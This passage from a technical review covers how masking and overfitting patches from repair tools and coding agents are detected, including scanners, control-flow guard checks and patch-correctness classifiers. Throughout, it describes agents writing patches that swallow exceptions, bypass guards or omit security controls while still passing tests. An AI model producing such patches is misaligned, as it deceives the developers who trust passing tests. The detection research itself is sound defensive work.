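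SonarQube, another scanner, gives a different ranking. Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026), in *Beyond Bug Fixes*, ran it on 1,210 bug fixes that agents wrote and Python projects merged. The most common problems were duplicated strings, overly complex functions and unused parameters. *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (2025) lists an exception rule among the SonarQube issues found most often in several models' Java code, but that rule flags code that throws a generic exception instead of a specific one. This still leaves the failure visible, so it isn't a masking edit, although it may lead callers to use broad handlers.

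Neither Liu and colleagues nor Cynthia and colleagues compared the agents with human programmers, so we can't tell from their counts whether agents swallow exceptions more often than people do.

### Scanning only what the patch changed

A mature project may contain hundreds of broad exception handlers, many of them deliberate. If a filter scanned whole files, it would reject correct patches because of handlers that were already there. The filter needs to report only problems that the patch introduced.

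Liu and colleagues run the same tools on the code before and after each commit. They pair issues that have the same rule and message and are on the same or a nearby line, since inserting code moves the lines below it. They count an unpaired issue in the new version as introduced by the commit if it is on a line the commit changed.

This works well for a new handler but can miss other masking patches. A patch that deletes a check adds no suspicious code, and Liu and colleagues leave out commits that only delete code. The method also misses a patch that removes the `raise` from an existing broad handler. Pylint then starts to warn about the `except` line, but the method discards the warning because the patch didn't change that line. A filter for masking patches should keep every new warning, even on an unchanged line.

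The filter's remaining gap is faults that were in the code before the patch. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) examines 170 insecure patches that passed functional checks, from seven agent frameworks running GPT-4o-mini. Of these, 48.2% failed by leaving out a security control that the task required. One of the 170 was meant to repair code that built a shell command from a user's input. It added a length check and renamed some variables but kept the dangerous call, and it passed the tests because they used only harmless input. Comparing warnings before and after the patch would match the two warnings about that call and report nothing new. For a security fix, the filter therefore also has to confirm that the original warning is gone.

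Counting warnings in bulk also lets unrelated fixes offset a new handler that hides errors. The *OmniCode* benchmark (Sonwane, Tu and colleagues, 2026) includes tasks in which an agent has to clear a list of linter warnings. The score is the number of warnings resolved minus the number introduced, divided by the original number, and it is zero if any test fails. If the tests passed, a patch that cleared all nine original warnings but added one for a swallowed exception would score 0.89. This scoring is reasonable for a style exercise, but a filter for masking patches shouldn't allow that offset.

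The patterns also need testing. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) searched the lines added in 8,933 pull requests for text patterns associated with security weaknesses. An early version of one pattern, meant to find unsafe file paths, also matched ordinary import statements, which inflated the count for its category about 150-fold. Kraishan then restricted the pattern to calls that open files.

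### Does every path still pass the guard?

The rules so far inspect the shape of an edit. For the permission check, it would be more useful to know whether anyone can now edit a document without passing the expiry test. A control-flow check can determine this if someone marks the guard and the operation it protects. In `may_edit`, the guard is the expiry test, and the protected operation is any `return` that can give a true value.

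1. Build the control-flow graph of the patched function. Include an arrow from every statement that may raise an exception to the handler that would catch it.
2. Remove the arrow that leaves the guard when a user passes the test.
3. Search forward from the function's entry. If the search still reaches a protected operation, some path bypasses the guard.

Compiler writers use a closely related idea called dominance. Node A dominates node B if every path from the entry to B goes through A.

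In the original function, removing that arrow makes the final `return` unreachable. In the version that catches `KeyError` and passes, the search can still reach the final `return` by following the exception from the failed lookup through the handler. If the graph leaves out exception arrows, the search misses that path and this version looks safe.

The table below shows the check's results for the six edits and for two masking patches from the opening example. It also shows whether the handler rules in Pylint and Bandit, with default settings, flag each one.

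| Edit | Lets in an editor with no expiry date? | Handler rules warn? | Guard check rejects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the check | yes | no | yes |
| `return True` at the top | yes | no | yes |
| Always-true condition | no | no | no |
| Handler that passes | no | yes | no |
| Handler that returns `True` | yes | yes | yes |
| Legitimate guard | no | no | no |
| `except KeyError: pass` around the check | yes | no | yes |
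| Substituted default | yes | no | no |

The guard check rejects four of the five edits that fail open, and it accepts the real fix, which the early-exit rule rejects. It misses the substituted default because every path still goes through the expiry test. That test now compares today's date with an invented one, and detecting this requires tracing where the guard's input comes from. The check also accepts the always-true condition, which locks everybody out, because it detects only paths that bypass the guard.

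The method is harder to apply to real programs. Somebody has to specify which conditions are guards and what they protect. A tool could instead list the conditions that every path to an operation passed in the old version and report any that the patch removed, but it would also flag correct fixes that remove a condition. The guard may also be in a different function from the operation, so the graph has to follow calls. Almost any Python statement can also raise an exception. If the graph includes all of these exceptions, it will contain paths that never occur in practice, which leads to false rejections. If it leaves some out, the method may miss a real bypass.

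### AIRA's comparison of AI and human code

Parris built a scanner, AIRA, specifically for code that hides its own failures. Its name stands for AI-Induced Risk Audit. Parris suspects that training on human feedback encourages such code, because people rate a program that crashes lower than one that returns a wrong answer. AIRA has 15 checks:

- **Hidden failures:** returning success after a critical operation fails, losing audit records silently, suppressing exceptions broadly, and continuing after a failed start-up.
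- **Weakened safeguards:** fallbacks scattered through the code, flags that switch protections off, and safety rules that are looser outside production.
- **Misleading results:** returning an empty value that could mean either "nothing found" or "failed", and presenting degraded output as reliable.
- **Unreliable execution:** background tasks that nothing supervises, repeated writes with no protection against duplicates, and random settings in code that makes decisions.
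- **Tests:** fewer tests of failures than of normal use.
- **Left to human reviewers:** parallel pieces of logic that have drifted apart, and outputs with no traceable origin.

The main study compares 955 files from AIDev, a dataset of pull requests by coding agents, with 955 files from pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. Parris matched the two groups on programming language and file size and took no more than four human files from any one repository. The AI group had 0.435 high-severity findings per file and the human group 0.242, a ratio of 1.8.

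| High-severity findings per file | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 0.682 | 0.367 |
| Python | 0.293 | 0.129 |
| TypeScript | 0.319 | 0.224 |

Of the checks Parris reports, exception handling showed the largest difference, with 263 failures in the AI group and 185 in the human group. The human group had more failures on unsupervised background tasks (96 against 80), and three other checks were about even, so the scanner doesn't score AI code worse on everything.

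These results are still weak evidence about masking patches. AIRA scanned whole files, and a file that an agent edited may consist mostly of older code by people. The result also depends on which patterns Parris chose to count as high severity. Counting findings of every severity gives 1,196 for the AI group and 914 for the human group, a ratio of only 1.3. Nobody confirmed that the pattern matches were defects, and Parris notes that some of the flagged behaviour may be intentional. A few files can also greatly shift the averages. In an earlier pilot with 300 files in each group, one human-written file accounted for 22 of the 32 high-severity findings in human TypeScript, and Python showed almost no difference between the groups.

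Other comparisons between agents and people give different results depending on what they count. Loker (2025), in *Our new report*, says that gaps in error handling were nearly twice as common in AI-written pull requests, but Loker was writing for CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review. Kraishan, who also took the agents' code from AIDev, found security patterns in only 2.9% of agents' pull requests, compared with 4.6% of people's. Those patterns cover weaknesses such as hardcoded passwords but nothing about exceptions, so agents could well still swallow more exceptions than people do.

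Parris also had a language model, MiniMax-M2, apply the same checks to some of the code. On three files small enough for the model to read in full, the scanner reported 22 failed checks, and the model judged that 17 of those passed. The paper's headline ratio of 44 to 1 matches the results for a single directory, where the scanner reported 222 findings and the model reported 5. Parris cautions that long prompts were cut short in the larger scans.

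Parris takes the disagreement to mean that the model missed hidden failures. That may be right, but there were no confirmed defects to compare against, and the figures would be the same if the scanner had flagged a lot of harmless code and the model had correctly accepted it. The files also came from the private systems where Parris first noticed the pattern and designed the checks, so they are an unusually favourable test for the scanner.

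## How do patch-correctness classifiers decide?

A patch-correctness classifier learns which edits are suspicious from patches that someone has already judged, whereas people who write anti-pattern rules decide this in advance. The classifier takes a faulty program and a plausible patch, and outputs a probability that the patch is correct or, in some designs, overfitting. A threshold, often one half, turns this probability into a decision.

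None of the classifiers below treats masking patches as a separate class, so their published results cover all kinds of overfitting patches. Most papers report accuracy first, which is the share of all decisions that are right. Like the detection rate, accuracy can be high for a filter that rejects every patch, at least when most patches in the collection are incorrect.

### How the labels are made

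The labels have to come from something stronger than the tests that accepted the patches. Usually, someone compares each patch with the reference fix by the program's developers and judges whether the two do the same thing. Wang and colleagues collected 902 patches that the repair tools' own developers labelled by hand in this way. Matching the text isn't enough, because a correct patch can differ from the reference fix. In a study of 177 patches judged correct, cited by Wu and colleagues, 45 differed in wording from the developers' fix and some changed a different place in the code.

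Ye, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Classification of Overfitting Patches with Statically Extracted Code Features*, labelled a much larger set automatically. They started with 62,824 patches from an earlier experiment with 11 Java repair tools. After they removed duplicates and patches that failed the projects' own tests, 15,857 remained. They then used EvoSuite, a test generator, to create new tests that record how the reference version behaves, and labelled the 8,299 patches that failed at least one of these tests "overfitting". The other 7,558 passed, but generated tests can also miss errors, so Ye and colleagues used 2,003 fixes by the projects' developers as correct examples instead.

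As a result, all the overfitting examples came from tools and all the correct ones came from people. A classifier could do well on such data by recognising human-written code, without learning much about correctness.

### ODS: hand-designed features

Ye and colleagues used these labels to train ODS (Overfitting Detection System). It works on syntax trees, which represent code as nested parts. For example, an `if` statement is a node with its condition and body as branches.

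1. Build the syntax trees of the faulty and the patched code, and list the insertions, deletions, updates and moves that turn one into the other.
2. Convert the list into 202 features. Most are yes-or-no facts, such as whether the patch removes a whole block or uses a global variable.
3. Feed the features to a model made of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before it. The output is the probability that the patch is overfitting.

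Of the 202 features, 150 describe the code. These cover 50 properties, each checked in the changed statements, in up to three statements before them and in up to three after. Another 26 record common repair patterns, such as wrapping code in an exception handler or adding a condition that leads to a `return`. The last 26 describe the context, for instance whether similar variables nearby have a null check.

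In one test of ODS, Ye and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation on the 902 patches. They split the patches into ten parts, trained on nine, tested on the tenth and repeated this until every part had been the test set. Patches for the same project could therefore appear in both the training and test sets. In two other tests, they removed every patch for a project from the training data before testing on that project.

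| Test patches | Split | Overfitting patches rejected | Correct patches rejected | Accuracy | Accuracy of rejecting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 902 | ten-fold | 620 of 654 (95%) | 66 of 248 (27%) | 88.9% | 72.5% |
| 139 | by project | 70 of 110 (64%) | 5 of 29 (17%) | 67.6% | 79.1% |
| 10,024 | by project | 5,808 of 8,299 (70%) | 327 of 1,725 (19%) | 71.9% | 82.8% |

On new projects, ODS had lower accuracy than a filter that rejects everything, but it was far more useful because it kept about four in five correct patches. The authorship problem described above affects the 10,024 patches but not the 139, because tools also wrote the 29 correct patches among them. ODS kept 24 of those 29, so it can't have relied only on the difference between human and machine code.

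Ye and colleagues also tested ODS on one repair tool at a time, leaving that tool's patches out of the training data. ODS rejected 50 of 52 overfitting patches from Arja, which searches through edits much as GenProg does, but only 18 of 56 from SequenceR, which generates patches with a neural network.

ODS's design lets people inspect what it learned. Removing a whole `if` block was associated with overfitting, as Tan and colleagues' rule on control statements would suggest, and so were adding a control statement and changing a constant. Moving existing code and editing a single line were associated with correct patches. Because ODS weighs many features together, it can accept a patch that deletes an `if` statement, which the anti-pattern rule can't do.

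ODS's mistakes are also easy to trace. It rejected three patches identical to the developers' fixes. Each patch replaced a method call with a call to another version of the same method that takes different arguments, and none of ODS's 202 features records that change.

### ComPass: a representation learned from code

In *ComPass*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026) have a neural network learn its own features. They start with BERT, a small language model trained on ordinary text, which turns a piece of code into a vector of 768 numbers. In the first stage of training, they use contrastive learning to teach BERT to give similar vectors to pieces of code that behave the same but look different.

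1. Take a piece of code, $x$, and rewrite it with a rule that should preserve its behaviour. There are 18 such rules, including renaming a local variable and turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop. The rewritten version, $x^+$, forms a positive pair with $x$.
2. Use the other pieces of code in the same training batch as negative examples, $x^-_j$.
3. Measure how similar the vectors are by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.
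4. Adjust the network to reduce this loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(x,\,x^+)}}{e^{\mathrm{sim}(x,\,x^+)} + \sum_j e^{\mathrm{sim}(x,\,x^-_j)}}$$

The loss falls as $x$ moves closer to its rewritten version and further from the negative examples. With one negative example, the loss is 0.40 if $x$ has a similarity of 0.9 to the rewritten version and 0.2 to the negative example. If the two similarities are swapped, the loss is 1.10.

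The first stage needs no labels. Zhang and colleagues used rewriting rules to generate 1.23 million variants of 485,106 pieces of code for it. In the second stage, the network encodes the faulty code and the patched code as separate vectors. It combines the two vectors in several ways, including subtracting one from the other, and passes the result to a small classifier. They trained the encoder and classifier together on labelled patches, using the same rewriting rules to expand the set from 2,274 patches to 10,983.

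In five-fold cross-validation on the 2,274 patches, ComPass had an accuracy of 88.35% and a detection rate of 88.69%. Its precision was 87.50%, so seven in eight of the patches it rejected were overfitting. Without contrastive learning, accuracy fell to 84.72%. When Zhang and colleagues trained the classifier on patches from all but one project and tested it on the remaining one, accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 81.0%. The test projects were still not entirely new to the network, because the unlabelled code came from the same benchmark.

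ComPass's headline accuracy is less impressive than it looks. Developers wrote 965 of the 1,169 correct patches and tools wrote the other 204, while all 1,105 overfitting patches came from tools. A rule that accepted every developer's patch and rejected every tool's patch would be 91.0% accurate without examining any code. ComPass doesn't receive the author's name, but it could pick up differences in style between developers' and tools' patches. The published rates imply that it rejected about 140 correct patches. If tools wrote most of those, ComPass would reject a large share of the patches that a repair tool most needs to keep.

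The pre-training also has limits for masking patches. The negative examples are unrelated pieces of code, so the network learns to tell a sorting routine from a date parser. It gets no direct practice at telling a function from the same function with one check missing. One of the 18 rules could even teach the wrong lesson. It swaps two adjacent statements that share no variables, and, taken literally, it would apply here:

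```java
checkAccess(user);
deleteFile(path);
```

If `checkAccess` throws an exception for users without permission, swapping the lines makes the program delete the file before the check. Zhang and colleagues reviewed the rules by hand but acknowledge that some rewrites may change behaviour in some corner cases.

Zhang and colleagues show one overfitting patch that ComPass accepted. The faulty method returned null for any string that began with two minus signs. The patch deleted the branch that did this and added a harmless-looking null check, which can never run because the line above already throws an exception for null.

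ComPass cuts off its input after 512 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the edit in a long method comes after that point, the faulty and patched versions produce the same vector.

### Invalidator: conditions that hold when the program runs

ODS and ComPass never run the program. *Invalidator* (Le-Cong, Luong and colleagues, 2023) adds evidence from test runs in the form of invariants. An invariant is a condition that held at a given point in the program on every observed run, for example that a counter was larger when a method finished than when it started. The tool Daikon finds these conditions by recording the values of variables and comparing them with 311 templates. It uses only the runs it recorded, so another input might break a condition it reports.

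Invalidator compares the faulty program, the patched program and the reference version.

1. Run the passing tests on the faulty program and the reference version. Conditions that hold in both count as correct behaviour.
2. Run the failing tests on the same two programs. Conditions that hold in the faulty program but not in the reference version count as faulty behaviour.
3. Run both sets of tests on the patched program. Reject the patch if it loses any condition from step 1 or keeps any condition from step 2.
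4. If neither happens, compare the text of the three programs. CodeBERT, a relative of BERT trained on code, turns each into a vector, and a simple statistical model estimates from the differences how likely the patch is to be overfitting. Reject the patch if the estimate is above 0.975.

Invalidator needs the reference fix for every patch it classifies, so it can score repair tools on bugs that have already been fixed but can't check a patch for an unfixed bug. ODS and ComPass need reference fixes only to label their training data.

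One of the paper's examples is a typical masking patch. A Java optimiser could loop forever, and the developers fixed it by stopping the loop once the result had settled. Kali inserted `if (true) return;` instead, so the loop always stopped after one pass. Daikon reported that the iteration counter grew during the method in both the faulty and the reference version, and that it grew by exactly one in Kali's version. Kali's patch still satisfies the original condition, because a counter that grows by one still grows. Invalidator rejects the patch because that condition is no longer on Daikon's list, and Invalidator treats two conditions as the same only if each implies the other. This rule gives the right result here, but it could also reject a correct patch that happens to make a method's behaviour more regular.

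In another example, a curve-fitting method threw an exception when it met a negative standard deviation. Nopol, a tool that repairs conditions, hid the error by letting the method throw the exception only when the value was exactly zero. Invalidator flagged the patch as incorrect because the method still passed the same type of object to the next method as the faulty version did, while the developers' fix did not. This suggests that the patch left the original code path unchanged, but a correct patch that solved the problem elsewhere might do the same.

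Le-Cong and colleagues trained the text model on 671 patches and chose its threshold with 75 others. They tested Invalidator on the same 139 patches as ODS, after removing duplicates from the training data. It rejected 86 of 109 overfitting patches and 3 of 30 correct ones, for an accuracy of 81%. Le-Cong and colleagues count one more patch as correct than Ye and colleagues do. Because only 30 patches were correct, the 95% confidence interval for the false rejection rate is wide, from about 2% to 27%.

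Much of this performance depends on access to the developers' reference fix. The invariant rules alone caught 51% of the overfitting patches, and the text model alone caught 74 of the 109. When Le-Cong and colleagues withheld the reference fix, the text model caught only 36.

### Language models that read the patch

A large language model can judge a patch without training on labelled patches, if the prompt contains enough information. *Automatic Patch Correctness Assessment with Large Language Model* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes such a prompt for StarCoder-7B, an open model trained on code. The prompt contains a description of the bug, the error trace, the failing tests, the test coverage and up to ten similar labelled patches. It ends with a question about whether the patch was wrong or correct, and the method compares the probabilities the model assigns to the words "wrong"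 and "correct".

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on one repair tool's patches at a time, using labelled examples from the other tools. Accuracy averaged 84.4% across 22 tools. Of the 825 patches these tools produced, the method rejected 584 of the 646 overfitting ones (90%) and 70 of the 179 correct ones (39%), which raised the share of correct patches from 22% to 64%. Rejecting all 825 patches would have given an accuracy of 78%.

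Almost all of the benefit came from the labelled examples:

| Information in the prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Patch only | 75.4% |
| Patch, bug description and error trace | 75.7% |
| Patch, failing tests and coverage | 76.0% |
| Patch and labelled examples | 84.0% |
| Everything | 84.4% |

This may be because the retrieved examples are sometimes very similar to the patch under test. In the prompt that Zhou and colleagues print, the patch under test disables a block with `if (false)`, and a retrieved example edits the same lines. The split separates patches by tool but not by bug, so the model can learn how people judged other tools' attempts at the same repair. A bug that no tool has tried to fix before would have no such examples.

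Results for models given no examples are harder to interpret. As a comparison for ComPass, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 only the faulty and the patched code. It rejected 95% of the overfitting patches but also about 65% of the correct ones. The prompt's wording may have contributed, because they instructed the model to fill in a field called `is_overfitting` with 0 for an overfitting patch and 1 for a correct one, the reverse of what the name suggests.

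Researchers have also trained language models for the task. *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning with Attributed Patch Semantic Graph for Automated Patch Correctness Assessment* (2025) adjusts a small part of a language model and adds a graph that represents the patch. *RePaCA* (Fuster-Peña, de-Fitero-Dominguez and colleagues, 2025) trains a 3-billion-parameter model to write out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. For each patch, the model produces eight answers. An answer earns 2 points for correctly identifying an overfitting patch, 1 point for correctly identifying a correct one and nothing for a wrong verdict, plus up to 1 point for following the format. Training then increases the probability of answers that score above the group's average. For example, if two of the eight answers identify an overfitting patch, the average is 0.5 before format points, so those two score 1.5 above it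 and the other six score 0.5 below.

Fuster-Peña and colleagues chose the unequal rewards because overfitting patches were harder for the model to recognise. If the model gives a patch probability $p$ of being overfitting, rejecting it earns $2p$ points on average and accepting it earns $1-p$. Rejection therefore has the higher expected reward whenever $p$ is above one third, so the scheme favours catching overfitting patches even if more correct patches are rejected.

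The reported accuracy is 83.1%, from five-fold cross-validation on 1,183 patches. The collection is nearly the same as the one Zhou and colleagues used, but this test includes the developers' own patches, so it has the same authorship problem as ComPass. Fuster-Peña and colleagues also present the written reasoning as an explanation of the verdict. But the reward depends only on the verdict and the format, so a correct verdict with a bad argument still receives the full reward.

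*Scalable Supervision for Software Agents via Patch Reasoning* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) has the model judge four patches for the same issue at once and rewards it for the share it gets right. This reduces the chance of rewarding lucky guesses, because a coin flip would get a single patch right half the time but all four only one time in 16. Comparing patches also gives the model more information, since one patch may handle a case that another misses. Before any training, judging patches in groups instead of one at a time raised the accuracy of an earlier Qwen model from 55.9% to 61.9%.

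R4P is a 32-billion-parameter model trained on patches that an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote for 2,438 issues. It was tested on 1,340 patches by other agents from SWE-bench Verified, about half of them successful. R4P classified 72.2% of the patches correctly, and in 41.8% of the groups it got every patch right. GPT-5, with no special training, classified 76.2% correctly, and newer models may do better.

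R4P's training labels come from unit tests, not from a comparison with the reference fix, so it learns to predict whether a patch will pass the benchmark's tests. A patch that hides an error but passes those tests is labeled correct in training and in any evaluation that uses the same kind of label.

*Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework* (2026) presents RETRACE, a method meant to keep a finished patch from influencing the judgment. Without access to the patch, RETRACE uses the issue and the record of what the agent did to select evidence from the repository, build a chain of reasoning and state the intended repair. It then checks whether the patch makes that repair. This order prevents the verifier from inventing a justification for code it has already read. But the evidence comes from the agent's own work, so if the agent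 misread the bug, the intended repair may contain the same mistake.

### Signals from a deleted check and a swallowed exception

None of these papers tested its classifier on the permission function from the opening example, so the comparison below is analysis, not an experimental result. It covers two patches, one that deletes the expiry check and one that catches the `KeyError` and continues. ODS, ComPass and Invalidator handle only Java, so for them the comparison assumes an equivalent Java function.

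| Design | Signal from the deleted check | Signal from the swallowed exception |
|---|---|---|
| ODS | a removed `if` block | code wrapped in an exception handler |
| ComPass | the difference between two vectors | the difference between two vectors |
| Invalidator's invariant rules | a lost condition, if a passing test uses an expired record | probably none |
| Zhou and colleagues' prompt | removed lines and any similar labelled deletions | an error trace that names the exception the patch catches |
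| RePaCA | two versions of the function | two versions of the function |
| R4P | the issue and rival patches | the issue and rival patches |

The deleted check shows the clearest sign of overfitting under ODS, because removing an `if` block was one of the signs it associated with overfitting. The real fix also shows such a sign, since it adds a control statement. For the swallowed exception, ODS can detect the new handler but not its effect. A handler that returns `True` and one that returns `False` would have almost the same features, since none of those named in the paper records which value a function returns.

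Invalidator's rules can miss patches that swallow exceptions. They check for faulty conditions that the patch has kept, but on the failing test the patched function lets the editor in, which the faulty program never did. On the passing tests, every record has an expiry date, so the patch changes nothing. The decision would then fall to the text model, which compares the patch with the developers' code.

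Zhou and colleagues' prompt gives test coverage as a percentage for the whole suite. A figure of 94% doesn't show whether the tests ever used an expired record, and the model would need that information to assess the deleted check.

The swallowed exception is hard to judge mainly because the right answer depends on the project's policy of refusing malformed records. RePaCA receives only the two versions of the code, and neither includes the policy. R4P also receives the issue, but a report that contains only "the program crashes when a record has no expiry date" doesn't specify whether the program should refuse the record. A rival patch that refuses the editor would at least give R4P evidence that more than one behaviour is possible. RETRACE could find the policy if the agent had opened a file that states it, and could then reject the patch for not following it.

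## How far can classifiers and language-model judges be trusted on new patches?

Most datasets used to test patch-correctness classifiers contain one to four wrong patches for every correct one. A repair tool in daily use may produce a very different ratio, and that ratio alone can change how likely an accepted patch is to be correct.

Precision is the share of accepted patches that are correct. Recall is the share of correct patches that the filter accepts, so it equals 100% minus the false rejection rate.

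PraPR's patches are a hard case. Yang and colleagues labelled 83 of the 1,988 correct and 1,905 overfitting. Suppose a filter rejects 80% of the wrong patches and keeps 90% of the correct ones. It accepts about 75 correct patches and 381 wrong ones, so its recall is 90% but its precision is only 16%. In general, if a share $\pi$ of the patches is correct, and the filter has recall $r$ and detection rate $d$:

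$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,\pi}{r\,\pi + (1-d)(1-\pi)}$$

The same filter looks much better on other collections:

| Collection | Correct patches | Wrong patches | Correct patches accepted | Wrong patches accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 100 | 100 | 90 | 20 | 82% |
| Wang and colleagues' 902 patches | 248 | 654 | 223 | 131 | 63% |
| PraPR's patches | 83 | 1,905 | 75 | 381 | 16% |

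To reach 50% precision on PraPR's patches, the filter would have to reject 96% of the incorrect ones without rejecting any more of the correct ones.

Some papers define these measures for overfitting patches, but both refer to correct patches below. Yang and colleagues define precision as the share of rejected patches that are overfitting, so a filter that rejected all 1,988 patches would have a precision of 96%. ComPass's precision of 87.5% is also defined this way.

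### Nine checkers on PraPR's patches

In 2022, Yang and colleagues ran nine existing checkers on PraPR's patches. Three of them are scores that the repair tools S3, ssFix and CapGen use to rank patches. All three give higher ranks to patches closer to the faulty code, on the theory that a correct fix changes little. To classify patches with these scores, Yang and colleagues accepted as many top-ranked patches as there were correct patches in the collection, a number nobody would know in practice.

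Two other checkers learn from labelled patches. One is ODS, and the other feeds vectors from BERT into a simple statistical model. A sixth, Opad, generates new tests and rejects a patch if any of them crashes. The table covers only the 1,311 patches for the older version of Defects4J, because the published counts for ODS on the full collection don't add up.

| Checker | Incorrect patches rejected | Correct patches rejected | Precision |
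|---|---|---|---|
| S3 | 1,222 of 1,264 (97%) | 42 of 47 (89%) | 11% |
| ssFix | 1,221 of 1,264 (97%) | 43 of 47 (91%) | 9% |
| CapGen | 1,222 of 1,264 (97%) | 42 of 47 (89%) | 11% |
| BERT vectors | 822 of 1,049 (78%) | 15 of 42 (36%) | 11% |
| ODS | 1,034 of 1,263 (82%) | 32 of 46 (70%) | 6% |
| Opad, tests from EvoSuite | 148 of 1,264 (12%) | 0 of 47 (0%) | 4% |
| Opad, tests from Randoop | 238 of 1,264 (19%) | 12 of 47 (26%) | 3% |

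(The BERT row has fewer patches because Yang and colleagues removed those that overlapped with its training data.)

Only 83 of the 1,988 patches in the full collection are correct, so accepting every patch would give a precision of about 4%. The similarity scores found only four or five of the correct patches, and picking 83 patches at random would find three or four.

The theory behind the similarity scores fails here because PraPR changes only one line at a time, so its wrong patches are also close to the original code. Developers' fixes are less similar to the faulty code than PraPR's wrong patches are. The scores also depend on how a patch is written. One PraPR patch disables a block by changing its condition to `false`, which has the same effect as deleting the block, but one of ssFix's similarity measures gives the `false` version 0.83 and the deletion 0.34. A masking patch can therefore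 look like a small, careful edit if it disables a check instead of removing it. PraPR made this kind of edit in 54 of the 1,311 patches.

ODS rejected 70% of PraPR's correct patches, compared with 27% in its earlier cross-validation. Many of PraPR's edits replace one method call with another of the same type, which changes few of ODS's features. For one bug in a charting library, ODS accepted 23 of PraPR's 103 patches, only two of which were correct. ODS also rejected about 44% of the developers' own fixes, although developers' fixes were the only correct examples in its training data.

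The BERT classifier performed better on the older bugs. On bugs that appear only in the newer version of Defects4J, it rejected 66% of the overfitting patches and 47% of the correct ones.

Another checker ranks patches by naturalness, which is how predictable the code is to a language model. It adds up $-\log p$ over the tokens, where $p$ is the probability the model gave each token, and puts the patch with the lowest total first. For bugs with both correct and wrong patches, the first correct patch came in position 4.1 on average, out of an average of 9.6 patches. With the similarity scores, it came in position 6.3 to 7.2. In a random order, it would come in position 5.3 or so on average if each bug had one correct patch, and earlier if some had several. The similarity rankings therefore did worse than random order, and naturalness may have done slightly better.

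### Detectors against random choice

PraPR's mix is extreme because the tool tries every candidate it can. Williams, Avraam and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques*, looked for collections closer to what a developer would see. They required that every tool in a collection had run on the same kind of machine with the same time limit, and that people had checked the labels. Two existing collections qualified, both for Java bugs in Defects4J:

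- The larger has 819 patches for 92 bugs, which ten older repair tools produced with a limit of eight hours. Of these, 129 (16%) are correct.
- The smaller has 170 patches for 50 bugs from RepairLLaMA, a language model adapted for repair. Its labels count 63 (37%) as correct.

Williams and colleagues tested six detectors. One, MIPI, crashed on more than half of the larger collection, so they dropped it from the main comparison. The table compares their results for three of the others with those the detectors' developers reported, and adds a detector based on naturalness. Each cell gives the share of incorrect patches rejected, then the share of correct patches rejected.

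| Detector | Developers' own test | Ten older tools | RepairLLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalidator | 79%, 10% | 35%, 8% | 12%, 11% |
| Zhou and colleagues' prompt | 90%, 39% | 87%, 55% | 77%, 63% |
| BERT classifier | 78%, 47% | 71%, 73% | not given |
| Naturalness detector | not given | 49%, 46% | 23%, 21% |

Zhou and colleagues' prompt did best on the older tools' patches. It raised the share of correct patches from 16% to 40% among those it kept, but it rejected more than half of the correct ones. Its accuracy was 80%, while rejecting every patch would have scored 84%. The BERT classifier did slightly worse than chance, rejecting a larger share of the correct patches than of the wrong ones. Invalidator accepted nearly all of RepairLLaMA's patches. As published, it also needs the developers' fix, so its results here may overstate how well it would work on an unfixed bug.

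The naturalness detector accepted far more of RepairLLaMA's wrong patches than of the older tools'. Williams and colleagues suggest this is because code from a language model reads more naturally, whether or not it is correct. They also measured the correlation between each detector's verdicts and the correctness labels, where 1 means perfect classification and 0 means guessing. No detector scored significantly above 0 on RepairLLaMA's patches.

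They then asked whether a detector saves a reviewer any work compared with reading patches in random order. If a bug has $N$ patches and $K$ of them are correct, the chance of finding at least one correct patch after reading $n$ is:

$$1 - \binom{N-K}{n} \Big/ \binom{N}{n}$$

If two of ten patches are correct, a reviewer has to read six to have at least an 85% chance of finding a correct one, and eight to have at least a 95% chance. If a detector accepts both correct patches and three wrong ones, Williams and colleagues count four reviews, three of wrong patches and then one of a correct patch.

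The older tools had produced at least one correct patch for 45 of the 92 bugs. For 32 of these 45, reading randomly chosen patches until the chance of finding a correct one reached 95% took no more reviews than using the naturalness detector. By the same measure, random reading matched or beat Zhou and colleagues' prompt on 34 bugs, Invalidator on 37, the BERT classifier on 38 and FixCheck, which runs generated tests, on 43. Zhou and colleagues' prompt did badly mainly because it rejected every correct patch for 21 of the 45 bugs. Random reading does well because there are usually few patches to read. For more than half of the bugs in each collection, three randomly chosen patches were enough for an 85% chance of finding a correct one.

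Williams and colleagues conclude that current detectors offer limited practical benefit and that researchers should test new ones against random choice. The advice is sound, but the comparison favors random choice more than it appears to. For 16 of the 45 bugs, every patch was correct, so a detector could at best tie. Zhou and colleagues' prompt needed fewer reviews than random choice on 11 of the other 29. The review count also assumes that the reviewer reads all the wrong patches a detector accepts before any correct one. This gives four reviews in the example with ten patches, but someone reading the five accepted patches in random order would have a 90% chance of finding a correct one within three.

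The comparison also leaves out the 47 bugs for which no tool produced a correct patch. A detector that rejected every patch for these bugs would save the most work, because a reviewer without a detector would read them all and find no correct one. If nobody reviews the patches before they go into the program, reading patches at random isn't an alternative, and precision matters much more.

The detectors' mistakes differ enough that combining them might help. On the older tools' patches, the two detectors that run the program recognised 51 correct patches that both learned detectors rejected. The learned detectors caught 127 overfitting patches that no other detector caught. But running the program is slow. Invalidator took about three minutes per patch, while Zhou and colleagues' prompt took eight seconds.

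### How reliable are the labels?

All of these results depend on the labels being correct, but people often disagree about whether a patch is right. Wu and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment in which 35 professional developers judged 189 patches, with five independent judgments per patch. All five judgments agreed for 118 patches (62%). The developers did not maintain the programs, so even when they all agreed on a patch, they could have missed an unwritten requirement.

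Small error rates matter when correct patches are rare. If 1% of the overfitting labels on PraPR's patches were wrong, the collection would contain 19 more correct patches, an increase of nearly a quarter.

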